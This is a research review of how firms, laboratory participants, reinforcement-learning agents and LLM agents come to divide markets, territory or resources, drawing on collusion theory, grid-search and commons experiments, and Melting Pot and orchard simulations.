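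### Why divide products instead of sharing them?

When costs are equal, each firm earns 1,250 and buyers pay 75 whether the firms share both products at the monopoly output or divide them. But sharing can be sustained with a discount factor of at least 0.53, while dividing requires at least 0.69, because a firm that already makes 25 units of a product gains less by expanding than a firm that makes none gains by entering. On these figures, one would expect firms to share.

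Even when each firm makes one product more cheaply than its rival, a little sharing can make cheating less tempting. At costs of 40 and 50, suppose each firm makes 50 units of its own product and 10 of its rival's. The price is still 70, and each firm earns 1,700 per round. That is 100 less than without sharing, because each firm makes 10 units at the higher cost. But the best one-round deviation now gains only 125, and the threshold falls from 0.36 to 0.33. Bond and Syropoulos (2008), in *Trade costs and multimarket collusion*, find the same thing for firms in different countries. If neither shipping costs nor discount factors are too high, the firms do best when they sell in each other's home markets.

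Impatient firms could also keep the products strictly divided by producing more and charging less. If each made 66 units of its own product instead of 60, the price would be 67, entry would be less attractive, and the threshold would again be about 0.33 (0.325). So a price below the monopoly price does not rule out collusion.

One reason firms might still divide their markets completely is that entry is easy to detect. When firms share a market, each has to notice that its rival has made 37.5 units instead of 25, and rule out a change in demand as the cause of the lower price. If they divide the markets instead, a firm only has to notice that its rival is there at all. The sellers in Lin and colleagues' study saw their own share of each market every round, so any sale by a rival would have reduced that share below 100 percent.

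Byford and Gans point out that a division also leaves less to coordinate, because the firms need to care only about which markets each enters, not what each does in its own market. Firm 1 can find its best output of A by trial and error, as if it had no rival. This should matter especially for independent learners, which have no way to agree on how much each should make.

Visibility can also make it harder for firms to stay out of each other's markets. In Byford and Gans's model, firms first decide which markets to enter, see each other's choices, and then set prices or quantities. The incumbent can therefore respond to an entrant in the same round. If the firms set quantities, its best response is to produce less. At equal costs, it cuts its output from 50 units to 33.3, and the entrant earns 556 in its first round instead of 312.5. This larger gain from entry raises the threshold from 0.69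 to 0.80.

If the firms set prices and sell identical goods, the same warning makes entry pointless, because the incumbent cuts its price to cost before the entrant has sold anything. A division can therefore hold at almost any discount factor. When the firms have equal costs, the lowest discount factors that sustain a division are as follows:

| Arrangement | Firms set quantities | Firms set prices |
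|---|---|---|
| Sharing both products | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Dividing them, entry comes as a surprise | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Dividing them, rival sees entry and responds at once | 0.80 | about 0 |

A fixed cost for each market a firm serves can also favor division. Belleflamme and Bloch (2008), in *Sustainable collusion on separate markets*, show that when firms set quantities, sharing markets is easier to sustain if this cost is low, and dividing them is easier if it is high. In the equal-cost example with surprise entry, dividing becomes the easier of the two when the fixed cost reaches about 74 per product per round. A firm that shares pays the cost twice whether or not it cheats, so its threshold stays at 0.53. A firm that divides saves one payment as long as it stays out of its rival's market.

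Cartels with explicit agreements often divide markets. *FDI and International Collusion* (Sinha, 2019) cites a study of 81 international cartels that American and European authorities detected between 1980 and 2007, 80 percent of which had allocated territories or particular customers. The figure may overstate how common division is among all cartels, since an arrangement that rivals can easily monitor may also be easier for authorities to detect.

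### Cost gaps and extra firms

In the quantity-setting example, a bigger cost advantage makes a division easier to sustain. If the cheaper maker's cost stays at 40 and the other's rises from 50 to 60, the gain from entry falls from 200 to 50, and the threshold falls from 0.36 to 0.15.

The effect reverses under price competition with surprise entry. Sinha analyzes firms in two countries, with shipping cost in place of the cost gap. An entrant can match the monopoly price and take the whole market for one round. In the price war that follows, each firm keeps its own market by charging exactly the rival's cost of supplying that market.

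With costs of 40 and 50, an entrant that takes the whole market at a price of 70 gains 20 × 60, or 1,200. In the price war that follows, it charges 50 for its own product, sells 100 units and earns 1,000 per round instead of 1,800. The threshold is 1,200/(1,200 + 800), or 0.6. With costs of 40 and 60, the entrant gains only 600, but it loses only 200 per round in the price war because it can still charge 60 at home. Retaliation does little harm to a firm with a large cost advantage, so the threshold rises to 0.75.

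*Multi-market collusion with territorial allocation* (Bhattacharjea and Sinha, 2015) uses this logic to explain why cheaper shipping can make it easier for firms to divide territory, even though one would expect it to increase competition.

They describe a second paradox, in which extra firms can make a division easier to sustain. If two firms, not one, can make each product for 40 while outsiders can make it for 60, each firm gets only half of its home market's profit, or 900. It can cheat by undercutting both its neighbor and the firms abroad, for a total of 2,400 in one round. But a price war between neighbors with equal costs then drives profits to zero, so the threshold is 0.625, lower than the 0.75 for one firm per product. If outsiders' costs are 50, the extra firms instead raise the threshold from 0.6 to 0.7.

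Byford and Gans say that their threshold always rises with the number of firms, but it does not when firms set quantities. With one product per firm and equal costs, their formula gives 0.80 for two firms, 0.78 for three, 0.79 for four and 0.80 for five. A third firm adds another market to invade, but it also makes all-out competition less profitable for each firm.

In *Market sharing agreements and collusive networks*, Belleflamme and Bloch (2004) model many firms as a network in which each link is a pact between two firms to stay out of each other's markets. When firms and markets are alike, the stable networks consist of groups in which every member has a pact with every other, and each group has to exceed a minimum size. These networks typically have fewer pacts than would be best for the industry, but more than would be best for society. In their 2001 draft, they add that when firms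 or markets differ, there may be too few pacts even for society. Unlike separately trained agents, these firms can make binding agreements, but the last result raises the possibility that some division of markets benefits society.

### Who gains from a division

When the firms in the example divide the markets between them instead of competing, they gain at the buyers' expense. Whether they gain more than the buyers lose depends on how much the firms' costs differ.

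At costs of 40 and 50, division cuts the output of each product from 73.3 units to 60. With this demand curve, consumer surplus is *Q*²/4, so it falls from 1,344 to 900 per product, which is 67 percent of its competitive level. Profits rise from 1,444 to 1,800. Total surplus, the sum of the two, falls from 2,789 to 2,700, which is 97 percent of its competitive level.

Total surplus falls by only 89 when the firms divide the markets, because competition here is wasteful. When they compete, the higher-cost firm supplies 26.7 units of each product, at 10 more per unit than the other firm would have spent. Division saves that 267. But buyers go without 13.3 units that they valued at 66.7 each on average and that the lower-cost firm could have made for 40 each, a loss of 356.

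When costs are 40 and 60, the saving from division is larger than the loss. Under competition the higher-cost firm supplies only 13.3 units, but each costs 20 more to make than it would at the other firm, so the waste is again 267. Competition now adds only 6.7 units to what a single firm would make, and losing them reduces surplus by 189. Division therefore raises total surplus by 78, or 3 percent. Buyers still lose 211 per product, keeping only 81 percent of their competitive surplus, while the firms gain 289.

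One can find the exact point at which the balance tips. Let the lower cost be 40 and the higher one 40 + *g*. For gaps up to 30, competition yields, per product,

consumer surplus = (120 − *g*)²/9

profits = 2(60 + *g*)²/9 + 2(60 − 2*g*)²/9

The first profit term is the cheaper maker's and the second the other's. Adding everything up gives

total surplus = (28,800 − 480*g* + 11*g*²)/9

Division yields 2,700 whatever the gap, because the dearer maker produces nothing. The two are equal when

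11*g*² − 480*g* + 4,500 = 0

which has the solutions *g* = 150/11, or about 13.6, and *g* = 30. Below 13.6, division lowers total surplus. Between 13.6 and 30, it raises it. Buyers are worse off all the way up to 30.

At a cost gap of 30, the firms have nothing left to divide, because the cheaper firm's monopoly price is 70, which is also the other firm's cost of making a unit. The other firm therefore makes none, even if it is free to compete. *Multimarket Linkages, Cartel Discipline and Trade Costs* (Agnosteva, Syropoulos and Yotov, 2017) has the same cutoff in a model of firms in different countries. Trade stops when the shipping cost reaches half the difference between the production cost and the highest price any buyer would pay. Here that is half of 100 − 40, or 30.

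The table compares division with Cournot competition at four pairs of costs. The thresholds assume that entry is a surprise and retaliation is permanent. The last column shows how concentrated each product's market would be if the firms competed.

| Unit costs | Lowest δ for division | Consumer surplus ratio | Total surplus ratio | HHI under competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 0.69 | 56% | 84% | 0.50 |
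| 40 and 50 | 0.36 | 67% | 97% | 0.54 |
| 40 and 60 | 0.15 | 81% | 103% | 0.68 |
| 40 and 70 | none needed | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

In this example, the divisions that are easiest to sustain are also the least harmful. When firms have equal costs, a division saves nothing in production and does the most harm, but firms must also be most patient to sustain it. This pattern no longer holds if firms compete on price and can enter by surprise, because a larger cost gap then makes division harder to sustain.

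Firms can specialize completely without colluding. With costs of 40 and 70, each product has an HHI of 1 under ordinary competition. If firms compete on price, this happens at any cost gap. With costs of 40 and 50, the lower-cost firm charges just under 50 and sells about 100 units, while its rival sells none. The market shares are the same as under a collusive division, but the price is about 50 instead of 70, and consumer surplus is 2,500 instead of 900.

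Even the best possible arrangement would be completely specialized. For each product, the firm with the lower cost would make all 120 units that buyers value at 40 or more and sell them at cost, for a total surplus of 3,600. Both Cournot competition and division fall well short of that. *Asymmetry in Cournot Duopoly* reaches a related conclusion, that two firms making two products with different starting costs specialize less under competition than a benevolent planner would want.

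An observer therefore needs to know costs and prices, as well as market shares, to tell a harmful division from a harmless one. Suppose two firms set quantities, and one sells 60 units of its product at 70, with a unit cost of 40, while the other makes none of that product. If the other firm's unit cost would be 50, it is passing up a profit of 200 in that round, and its absence needs an explanation such as enforcement or habit. If its unit cost would be 70, it could not profit by entering, so its absence needs no such explanation.

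The observer also has to decide whose gains count. Bernheim and Whinston wrote, in a passage that Agnosteva and colleagues quote, that the effects of multimarket contact "are not necessarily socially undesirable". At costs of 40 and 60, that holds for total surplus but not for consumer surplus, unless the firms return at least 211 of their gain on each product to the buyers. Agnosteva and colleagues find that if the firms are patient and sell to a large enough market abroad, collusion can leave their home countries better off than competition would, because foreign buyers then bear much of the cost.

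## Laboratory experiments with people

Someone watching a real market has to guess the firms' costs. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the payoffs, decides who can talk to whom and records every move. That makes it much easier to see whether people have divided territory or labor, how they did it and who gained.

### Two people and a hidden unicorn

The grid search by Andrade-Lotero and Goldstone resembles the two-site game but has 64 sites instead of two. They paired 90 Indiana University students at random, and each pair played 60 rounds. Before each round, the computer hid a unicorn under one tile of an 8 by 8 grid or, with equal probability, left the grid empty. Both players opened tiles at the same time, each seeing only what lay under their own, and then guessed whether there was a unicorn.

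A player earned 32 points for a correct guess and lost 64 for a wrong one. Each player also lost a point for every tile that both had opened. If there was no unicorn and both players searched the whole grid, each got 32 − 64, or −32. If each searched a different half, both got 32.

Searching half the grid works only if the partner searches the rest. A player who has opened 32 empty tiles should still put the chance of a unicorn at one in three. On that evidence alone, guessing "absent" scores an average of 2/3 × 32 − 1/3 × 64 = 0 points. The player therefore needs to see the partner's guess, which appears on the screen.

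The division-of-labor index is the 0-to-1 score described earlier, which rises with coverage and falls with overlap. If one player opens the left half of the 64-tile grid and 4 tiles on the right, and the other opens the right half, the index is (64 − 4)/64, or 0.94, and each player earns 28 points for a correct guess. If the first player opens the whole grid instead, 32 tiles overlap, the index falls to 0.5 and a correct guess earns no points.

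Andrade-Lotero and Goldstone measured the index only in rounds without a unicorn, because players stop searching once one of them finds it. They counted 26 of the 45 pairs as successful. There are 2⁶⁴ ways to share out the tiles, about 18 quintillion, but only four stable and successful splits appeared:

- left and right halves
- top and bottom halves
- the inside and the outside of the grid
- everything and nothing, with one player searching the whole grid while the other waited for the answer

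Every perfect split gives both players 32 points, even if they do unequal amounts of work. In an all-nothing split, one player does all the searching.

The mean index rose from 0.36 in the first round to 0.74 in the last. These averages come from different sets of pairs (22 and 30) because only some pairs had an empty grid in each of those rounds. Before round 4, no player opened just one half of the grid, or just the inside or outside. No pair settled on a stable division before round 11, and most of the pairs that succeeded did so around round 20.

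In pilot runs with a 4 by 4 grid, players opened every tile despite the penalty. People may not bother to divide a job that is small enough for each to do alone.

### How the pairs found a split

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that people can coordinate on a focal point, a choice that stands out even though it is no better than the others. A couple who lose each other in a supermarket might both go to the spot each expects the other to think of. This works on the first try only if a single spot stands out. In the grid, several splits stand out, and two players who both think of dividing it into left and right halves still have to work out who takes which half.

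The students worked this out by reacting to each other. Players opened nearly the same tiles in the next round 79 percent of the time after a score of 29 or more, but only 16 percent of the time after a score of 16 to 28. This difference looks like "win stay, lose shift", a rule of repeating what worked and changing what didn't. The rule doesn't explain why players repeated themselves more often, 25 percent of the time, after scores below 16, so something besides the score was keeping some of them on nearly the same tiles.

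Players managed to divide the grid partly because they tended to stick with a set of tiles that already looked like half of an obvious split. When two players overlapped a lot, they divided the grid best if one kept to the same tiles and the other switched. In round 23 of one game, the overlapping tiles resembled the right half. The player whose tiles were closer to the right half kept to that half, and the other then opened the entire left half.

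Andrade-Lotero and Goldstone turned this into a model of how a player chooses what to search next:

1. The player has nine options. Eight are the regions that make up the four splits, and the ninth is to search at random. Each option has a starting weight, and its probability is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights.
2. If the player searched one of the eight regions last time and scored more than about 15, that region's weight goes up by 40.
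3. For each region, the model measures how similar the player's last tiles were to it, and how similar the overlap was to the opposite region. Similarity is the number of tiles two sets share, divided by the number in either set. If the two similarities add up to more than about 0.95, the region's weight goes up by 0.5.

The numbers are those that best fitted the students' choices, and the changes in weight are gradual near the thresholds.

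In the earlier case, one player opens the whole grid and the other opens the right half. Both score 0, so step 2 has no effect. For the first player, the left half gets 0.5 for similarity to the tiles opened and 1 because the overlap matches the right half exactly, a total of 1.5. The right half gets 0.5. The chance that this player searches only the left half next time rises from 0.3 percent to about 25 percent. If the player searches only the left half and scores 32, the chance of repeating that choice is about 98 percent, before the model allows for small slips.

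Without step 3, the model is a version of "win stay, lose shift". The full model fitted the students' choices better, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. Simulated pairs divided the grid about as efficiently as people when they used all three steps, but less efficiently when they used only the first two.

In another set of simulations, however, pairs without step 3 also learned to divide the grid, only more slowly, so the pull of obvious regions is not essential. The strength of the pull is uncertain because the fitting method did poorly at recovering known settings from data simulated with the full model. The model also cannot explain why the eight regions seemed obvious, since the researchers took them from what the students did.

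### When trespassing pays

A player who strays into a partner's half of the grid makes both of them lose points, whereas a trespasser in a shared fishery or forest can benefit. Janssen, Goldstone and colleagues (2008) studied this problem in *Effect of rule choice in dynamic interactive spatial commons*. Groups of five students moved around a shared screen collecting tokens worth a cent each. An empty cell could grow a new token only if a neighboring cell still had one, so a group that collected every token got nothing more that round. The players could see each other but could not talk.

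In the first round, all 33 groups cleared the screen of tokens, taking 82 seconds on average. Each player collected about 180 tokens, a third of the roughly 540 that slower harvesting would have yielded. The players could each have kept to a fifth of the screen, but anyone who harvested slowly would have left tokens for the others to take. Groups that kept playing under the same rules did no better in later rounds.

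In the second round, the researchers imposed private plots on nine other groups and let another 20 choose whether to have them. Each player in those 20 groups could pay 50 tokens toward having plots, and a group got them if at least three of its five players paid. Nine of the 20 groups got plots this way.

Players could still steal from a neighbor's plot, with a 10 percent chance of getting caught for each token. The fine was 5 tokens the first time, 10 the second and 15 after that. Before any fine, stealing a token gained half a token on average (1 − 0.1 × 5). After one fine it gained nothing on average, and after two it lost half a token.

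With this weak enforcement, players stole only about 16 tokens each, mostly from just over the border. They stole more when a neighbor's plot was fuller than their own, and they did not particularly target people who had stolen from them. Players collected 278 tokens each in groups that had chosen plots and 289 where the researchers had imposed them, compared with 178 in groups that had voted plots down.

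Most of the gain disappeared in the third round, when the plots were gone. Groups that had chosen plots collected a total of 1,002 tokens in that round, compared with 1,390 in the second and 892 in the first. (One sentence in the paper gives 1,390 as the third-round total, but this appears to be the second-round total, since it is five times that round's average of 278.) Players who had voted for plots seemed to keep harvesting slowly, which left more tokens for those who had voted against plots.

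People did create territories when they could talk. *TURFS in the lab* (Janssen and Ostrom, 2008) used a similar game. The title refers to the "territorial use rights" that give fishers their own areas of a fishery. Without communication, groups quickly exhausted the resource. After talking face to face, they divided up the space and slowed down in various ways. Players who had taken part in the earlier experiment with private plots tended to copy that arrangement, while newcomers needed an extra round but came up with a wider variety of rules.

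Janssen, Bousquet and Ostrom (2011), in *A multimethod approach to study the governance of social-ecological systems*, describe later groups of four that could chat by text for five minutes before a round. Some agreed to divide the screen into four areas. They also discussed whether to wait before harvesting, and how many seconds before the end everyone could start taking whatever was left. How much the players wrote and how evenly they shared the conversation explained a group's success better than the content of their messages did.

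In the same series of experiments, players could punish someone by giving up one token to take two from them. They did so, but it did not significantly increase the group's earnings unless they could also talk. Perhaps players who had never agreed on borders could not tell what they were being punished for.

Groups can keep to an agreement after they lose the ability to talk. In *The Role of Information in Governing the Commons* (Janssen, 2013), some groups could chat before each of the first three periods but not before the last three. After losing the chat, groups whose players could see the whole screen kept the resource at about the same level, but the resource declined in groups whose players could see only six cells in any direction. Only four groups had the full view and seven had the limited one, so the comparison is suggestive at best. Janssen, Lee and Tyson found that limiting what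 people could say affected groups more than limiting what they could see.

In *The Territorial Foundations of Human Property*, DeScioli and Wilson (2011) had participants earn cash by controlling characters that foraged and fought for food. When the food lay in patches, whoever reached a patch first was more likely to win a fight over it, but when it was spread evenly, fights were rare and arriving first gave no such advantage. This resembles Maynard Smith's owner-stays convention, which matters only where there is something worth fighting over.

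### Splitting an auction

People can also divide products without talking, though most pairs don't. Kwasnica and Sherstyuk (2007), in *Collusion and Equilibrium Selection in Auctions*, had groups of two or five people bid for two objects in up to 25 periods. Each bidder drew new private values from 1 to 100 for the objects every period. The two auctions ran at the same time and stayed open until bidding had stopped on both. Bidders could communicate only through their bids.

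In one of their examples, bidder 1 values A at 96 and B at 72, while bidder 2 values A at 6 and B at 54. If they compete, bidder 1 wins both objects for a total of 60 and makes a profit of 108. If each instead bids 1 on the object they value more and then stops, bidder 1 gets A and a profit of 95, bidder 2 gets B and a profit of 53, and the seller's revenue drops from 60 to 2.

Bidder 1 would have earned 13 more by competing in this period. But bidder 1 doesn't know the other bidder's values, and in another period the positions may be reversed. The split also wastes some value, because B goes to the bidder who values it at 54 instead of the one who values it at 72.

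Kwasnica and Sherstyuk classified a market as collusive if prices averaged less than half the competitive level. Only 3 of 30 two-person markets with newcomers met this standard, compared with 7 of 12 two-person markets whose bidders had already taken part in such a market. None of the five-person markets was collusive, whatever the bidders' experience.

In the collusive markets, bidders usually signaled what they wanted by bidding on their favorite object first. Among markets with no bonus for winning both objects, 20 of the 26 people in collusive markets did this at least three-quarters of the time, compared with 14 of 70 in competitive markets. These bids worked much like messages, although bidding was part of the game and not a channel built for communication.

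In the 13 collusive markets without a bonus, the pairs split the two objects in more than 80 percent of periods. When winning both objects brought a bonus, splitting them would have forfeited the bonus, so colluding pairs usually divided the periods instead, taking turns winning both objects.

Some bidders bid more than an object was worth to them, seemingly to punish rivals who wouldn't cooperate. Of the 79 bidders who did this in at least two periods, only one was in a collusive market. In markets without a bonus, 83 percent of these bids came after a rival had bid more than 5 on both objects, which Kwasnica and Sherstyuk counted as breaking with collusion. This is weak evidence of punishment, since people who are simply competing bid on both objects all the time.

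Bernheim and Whinston's theory suggests that sellers who meet in several markets may find it easier to limit competition, but several experiments found the reverse. In *Testing Forbearance Experimentally*, firms that met in several unrelated markets competed harder. Mason and Phillips found signs that when entry brought firms into contact in more than one market, output rose even in markets that nobody had entered.

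Phillips and Mason, in *Collusion in horizontally connected markets*, linked two duopolies by having one seller operate in both. Output rose in one market and fell in the other, and competitive behavior spread through the shared seller more readily than cooperative behavior. But each of the shared seller's two rivals operated in only one market, so neither could offer to stay out of one market in return for the other. These results don't refute the theory, which is about when multimarket contact makes collusion sustainable, not whether people will start colluding.

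### From students to other learners

The unicorn and auction experiments show that people can form a partition without being able to discuss it. The resource experiments suggest that this is much harder when people gain by trespassing, though those groups were also larger than the unicorn pairs and acted in real time. The same should be true of any learner that responds to rewards, because it faces the same difference in incentives.

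The students' method of finding splits is less likely to carry over to trained agents. The students could all see that a grid has a left half and a right half. A Q-learner with a separate table entry for each set of tiles doesn't represent halves, so nothing would steer it toward them. LLMs can probably identify the obvious splits. But the students' method also depended on one person holding still while the other moved, which is hard for identical copies.

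Students are not a reliable guide to other people. Janssen, Bousquet and Ostrom also describe resource games with 480 people in Colombia and Thailand, most of them villagers. Whether people trusted others in their community and felt accepted there mattered more than experience, though the researchers had expected fishers, for example, to do better at managing a simulated fishery. Anonymous pairs of students have no such relationships. The villagers chose among lotteries, rotations and quotas, not territories.

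Laboratory sessions may also be too short for people to learn to divide a market. Friedman, Huck and colleagues had people repeatedly choose how much to produce in a single market. They competed hard for the first 50 periods, as in earlier experiments, but then output began to fall. It often neared the Cournot level after about 100 periods and kept falling until pairs were colluding almost fully. Kwasnica and Sherstyuk's auctions ended after 25 periods at most, so some of the pairs they classified as competitive might have learned to divide the objects given more periods.

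## Simulated worlds: agents that claim space

In the first round of the token-collecting game, the students could not stop a neighbor from taking every token on the screen. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) had independent learners play a similar game in which they could remove each other from play.

The agents move around a grid and earn rewards by collecting apples. A bare spot can grow a new apple only if there are other apples within two squares. The chance per step is 1 percent with one or two apples nearby, 5 percent with three or four, and 10 percent with more. A patch that loses all its apples stays bare for the rest of the 1,000-step episode. Each agent can also fire a beam that removes any agent it hits from the game for 25 steps. The beam has no direct effect on anyone's score, but the target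 misses out on apples and the shooter spends time aiming.

Each agent learns separately by deep Q-learning, which replaces the Q-learner's table with a neural network. Each agent sees only the part of the map in front of it and receives reward only for its own apples.

An agent with a patch to itself has good reason to leave some apples uneaten. Suppose one apple is left, with four bare spots close by, and the agent discounts the future at 0.99 per step, as these learners did by default. Eating the apple is worth 1. Leaving it and eating whatever grows beside it yields 0.04 apples per step on average, which is worth about 4 today. But if there is a 5 percent chance per step that another agent will strip the patch, waiting is worth only about 0.6, so the agent should eat the last apple now. Waiting is the better choice only when that risk is below about 3 percent per step.

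When Perolat and colleagues trained one agent alone, it learned a nearly optimal way to harvest without running out.

### Plenty, collapse and recovery

With many agents learning at once, one agent's score reveals little about the group. Perolat and colleagues therefore tracked four measures:

- efficiency, the number of apples the whole group collects per step
- equality, which is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality
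- sustainability, the average step at which agents collect their apples
- peace, the average number of agents in play at any moment

If one of twelve agents collects 100 apples and the others collect 20 each, equality is 0.77. Sustainability is about 500 if the group harvests steadily for the whole episode, and about 250 if it harvests steadily but has stripped the map by step 500.

For roughly the first 900 episodes, apples were plentiful. The agents began by wandering at random, found no use for the beam and soon stopped firing it. They also got better at finding dense patches, eventually so good that the harvest collapsed from about episode 900. At the lowest point, the group collected less than half as many apples as it had when moving at random, and the apples ran out about halfway through the episode.

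The recovery began around episode 1,500, after agents learned to shoot rivals to save scarce apples for themselves. They later began to shoot when apples were less scarce too. Peace fell steadily, while efficiency and sustainability climbed to slightly above their original levels. If each of twelve agents spends a quarter of its time out of the game, only nine on average are harvesting at any moment, and the apples have time to grow back. In a comparison run without the beam, the agents often ran out of apples before the episode ended.

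Perolat and colleagues report that the orchard recovered in this last phase because the agents kept knocking each other out of it, which didn't require any of them to have a territory. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026) describes the phase as one in which agents balance immediate reward against preserving the commons, which makes it sound more like restraint than it was.

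### One armed agent among twelve

Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of twelve agents to find out whether it would claim a territory if it could. The armed agent kept to a smaller part of the map than the others and collected more apples. In a typical episode, it held a region in the lower left corner, drove others out with the beam and kept a healthy stock of apples there. The other eleven generally stripped the rest of the map.

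Force maintains this partition. Unlike a trespasser in the two-site game, an unarmed agent would gain by entering the one healthy patch, but the beam stops it. An intruder loses only 25 steps when hit, so it risks little by trying again, and the owner has to keep watch. The excluded agents don't get territories of their own and share what is left.

The experimenters also broke the symmetry themselves by arming only one agent. The result therefore shows how a learner behaves when it alone is armed, but not that equally armed learners will divide territory. Perolat and colleagues compare the result with the territories that people formed in Janssen and Ostrom's laboratory, but those people had first talked face to face.

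Unequal roles can also arise without a weapon. In *Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves* (2025), agents learned to avoid one another from symmetric starting positions and settled into a pattern where some bore more of the burden than others, much like a dove giving way to a hawk.

### Who gets the apples

Perolat and colleagues next armed all twelve agents and varied the walls. Three maps had the same apples in the same places, but the first had walled regions with one entrance each, the second had regions with three entrances each, and the third had no interior walls. A fourth map had single-entrance regions, and in one of them the apples grew closer together and so grew back faster.

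Rewards were more unequal on the maps where agents could easily defend a region. The agent that first learned to keep others out took the largest share. Its lead eventually faded when the regions were equally rich, but when one region was richer, the other agents never caught up. On maps with extra entrances or no walls, learning early brought no lasting advantage.

A further test mixed agents that used the beam with agents that didn't, in varying proportions. Late in training, an agent earned more with the beam than without it, whatever the others did, so self-interest would lead everyone to use it. Yet the group earned most when seven agents didn't use it. Some shooting protected the orchard, but too much wasted time and apples. Once more than five agents were peaceful, each additional shooter that became peaceful helped the remaining shooters and hurt the other peaceful agents.

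Territory in this orchard therefore conserves apples inside the border, because an owner that expects to be there later can wait to harvest them. It also pushes the other agents onto less land, which they then strip faster. The group gains only if the first effect outweighs the second, and even then the owner may take most of the gain.

Agents with walls and a beam may still fail to conserve apples. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) built a faster version of these orchards in *SocialJax*. Learners that each pursued their own reward scored 67 in an open orchard and 71 in one divided into two rooms, each with a single entrance that an agent could defend. On average, they left fewer than two apples. Teams that shared all their rewards scored 420 in the open orchard and 338 in the divided one. These teams are not independent learners, but their results show how much higher the selfish learners could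 have scored.

One possible reason for the difference from the 2017 result is that Guo and colleagues' main training runs used a single neural network for all the agents. If every agent learns the same thing at the same time, none can learn to hold a room before the others.

The walls did help agents that cared a little about each other. When each agent valued another's apple a quarter as much as its own, the score rose to 191 in the divided orchard but only to 70 in the open one. Guo and colleagues found that one greedy agent was enough to ruin an open orchard. In the divided one, the greedy agent had to strip the first room and then find its way into the second. Walls can thus protect a resource by slowing a trespasser down, even if no agent guards the entrance.

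### Painted borders

Melting Pot is a collection of more than 50 simulated worlds for testing how agents behave around strangers. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes three of these worlds, called Territory, in which agents get their rewards from land.

Each player claims walls by painting them in its own color, either by touching them or by flinging paint up to two squares. The paint takes 25 steps to dry. After that, the owner receives rewards from the wall at random, about once every 100 steps, until someone paints over it or destroys it. Players also carry a beam that does much more damage than the one in the orchard. Two hits destroy a wall permanently or remove a player for the rest of the episode. When a player is removed, all of its walls become free to claim.

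A painted wall yields the same reward whoever owns it, so a border here only saves the players what they would have lost by fighting. Taking a neighbor's land just transfers reward to the winner, and any wall destroyed in the fight is a loss to everyone.

Suppose two neighbors hold 20 dry walls each, with 500 steps left, so each can expect about 100 more payments. A player that eliminates its neighbor and immediately repaints the walls can collect about 95 extra payments after the paint dries, while a player that loses the fight forfeits its own 100. At even odds, an attacker loses 2.5 payments on average. If it wins 60 percent of the time, it gains 17. Maynard Smith's owner-stays convention requires the loss from a fight to exceed the value of the prize. Here the two are almost equal, so a small advantage from shooting first could be enough to end the peace.

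The three versions differ in how easily players can find a border:

- In Rooms, nine players start in separate rooms, which suggest an obvious division. To invade, a player has to break through walls that would otherwise have earned money.
- In Open, nine players start close together, some distance from the walls, and some areas have more walls than others.
- In Inside Out, five players start around the edge of a maze and work inward. The maze changes every episode, so they have to find new borders each time, without messages.

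Agapiou and colleagues explain how peace in Rooms can break down. A player that invades a neighbor leaves its own room undefended, which makes it worthwhile for another player to invade that room, and so on around the map.

Melting Pot tests a trained group of agents in a familiar world by adding players they have never met. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced the method, in which the agents do not learn during the test. Some tests put one stranger among trained agents, and others put one trained agent among strangers. The aggressive strangers received a bonus for shooting when they trained alongside other agents.

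| Test | Versions | What brings a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained group, one aggressive stranger | All three | Defending walls, or fleeing to free ones |
| One trained agent, all others aggressive | All three | Surviving attacks from any side |
| Trained group, one stranger that does nothing | All three | Dividing its share of the land without starting a war |
| One trained agent, all others do nothing | All three | Claiming as much as possible |
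| Trained group, one tolerant stranger | Inside Out | Tolerating it in return |
| One trained agent, all others tolerant | Inside Out | Claiming a large territory |

The score is the average reward of the trained agents alone, so it cannot distinguish agents that coexist with their neighbors from agents that succeed by taking their territory. The last test even favors an agent that exploits its neighbors' tolerance. Agapiou and colleagues suggest also measuring changes in the strangers' rewards, which would show whether the trained agents had gained at their expense.

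During training, each seat in the Territory games had its own learner, which trained for a billion steps. In the tests, however, the same learner could fill several seats, so some of the agents sharing a border were copies of each other.

Agapiou and colleagues usually scale the scores so that an agent moving at random gets 0 and a specialist trained on the test itself gets 1. In Inside Out, even the specialist did no better than random when it was alone among aggressive players, so high scores on that test mean little. More surprisingly, some trained agents did worse than random in Rooms when every other player stood still, and in Inside Out when all the others were tolerant. Perhaps they had learned to cope with active rivals but not to use free land.

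A competition based on Melting Pot gives another reason to be careful with Melting Pot scores. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) analyzed entries from 23 teams on 51 unfamiliar tests. The winner used hand-written rules tailored to particular worlds. The highest-scoring entries tended to do well on tests that did not call for cooperation, and some lower-scoring entries seemed better at following conventions and returning favors.

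*Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) turns Rooms into a two-player race. The first player to make a sole claim gets 1 point, the other loses 1, and later claims don't affect the score. This measures how fast agents can claim land, but not whether they can keep it or leave a neighbor's land alone.

### Language models in the orchard

LLM agents can reason about regrowth before they have seen an orchard collapse. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in a harvest game with hidden rules about which apples were valuable and how fast they grew back. Each team had five copies of one model. The copies had separate rewards, could not send messages and saw only their surroundings. They played five rounds of up to 400 steps on the same map and kept notes between rounds.

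Every team ate its last apple before the round was over. Claude Opus 5.5 kept its orchard alive much longer than the others by waiting for apples to regrow, and lasted longest in the second round. From the third round on, almost all its copies concluded that waiting wasn't worthwhile. One wrote, "Saving apples for regrowth rarely pays; eat the good ones before rivals do".

Guo and colleagues also formed a team of five different models. Claude soon stopped showing restraint, and the orchard died about as quickly as it had for teams of the other models. Each model played on only three maps, so small differences between models may not mean much, but all eight failed in the same way.

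Claude's conclusion agrees with the earlier calculation about the last apple, since waiting is a mistake if others are likely to strip the patch. The map had six patches and five agents, so each agent could have had its own. But the notes that Guo and colleagues quote are about when to eat, not about dividing the patches or keeping rivals out of them.

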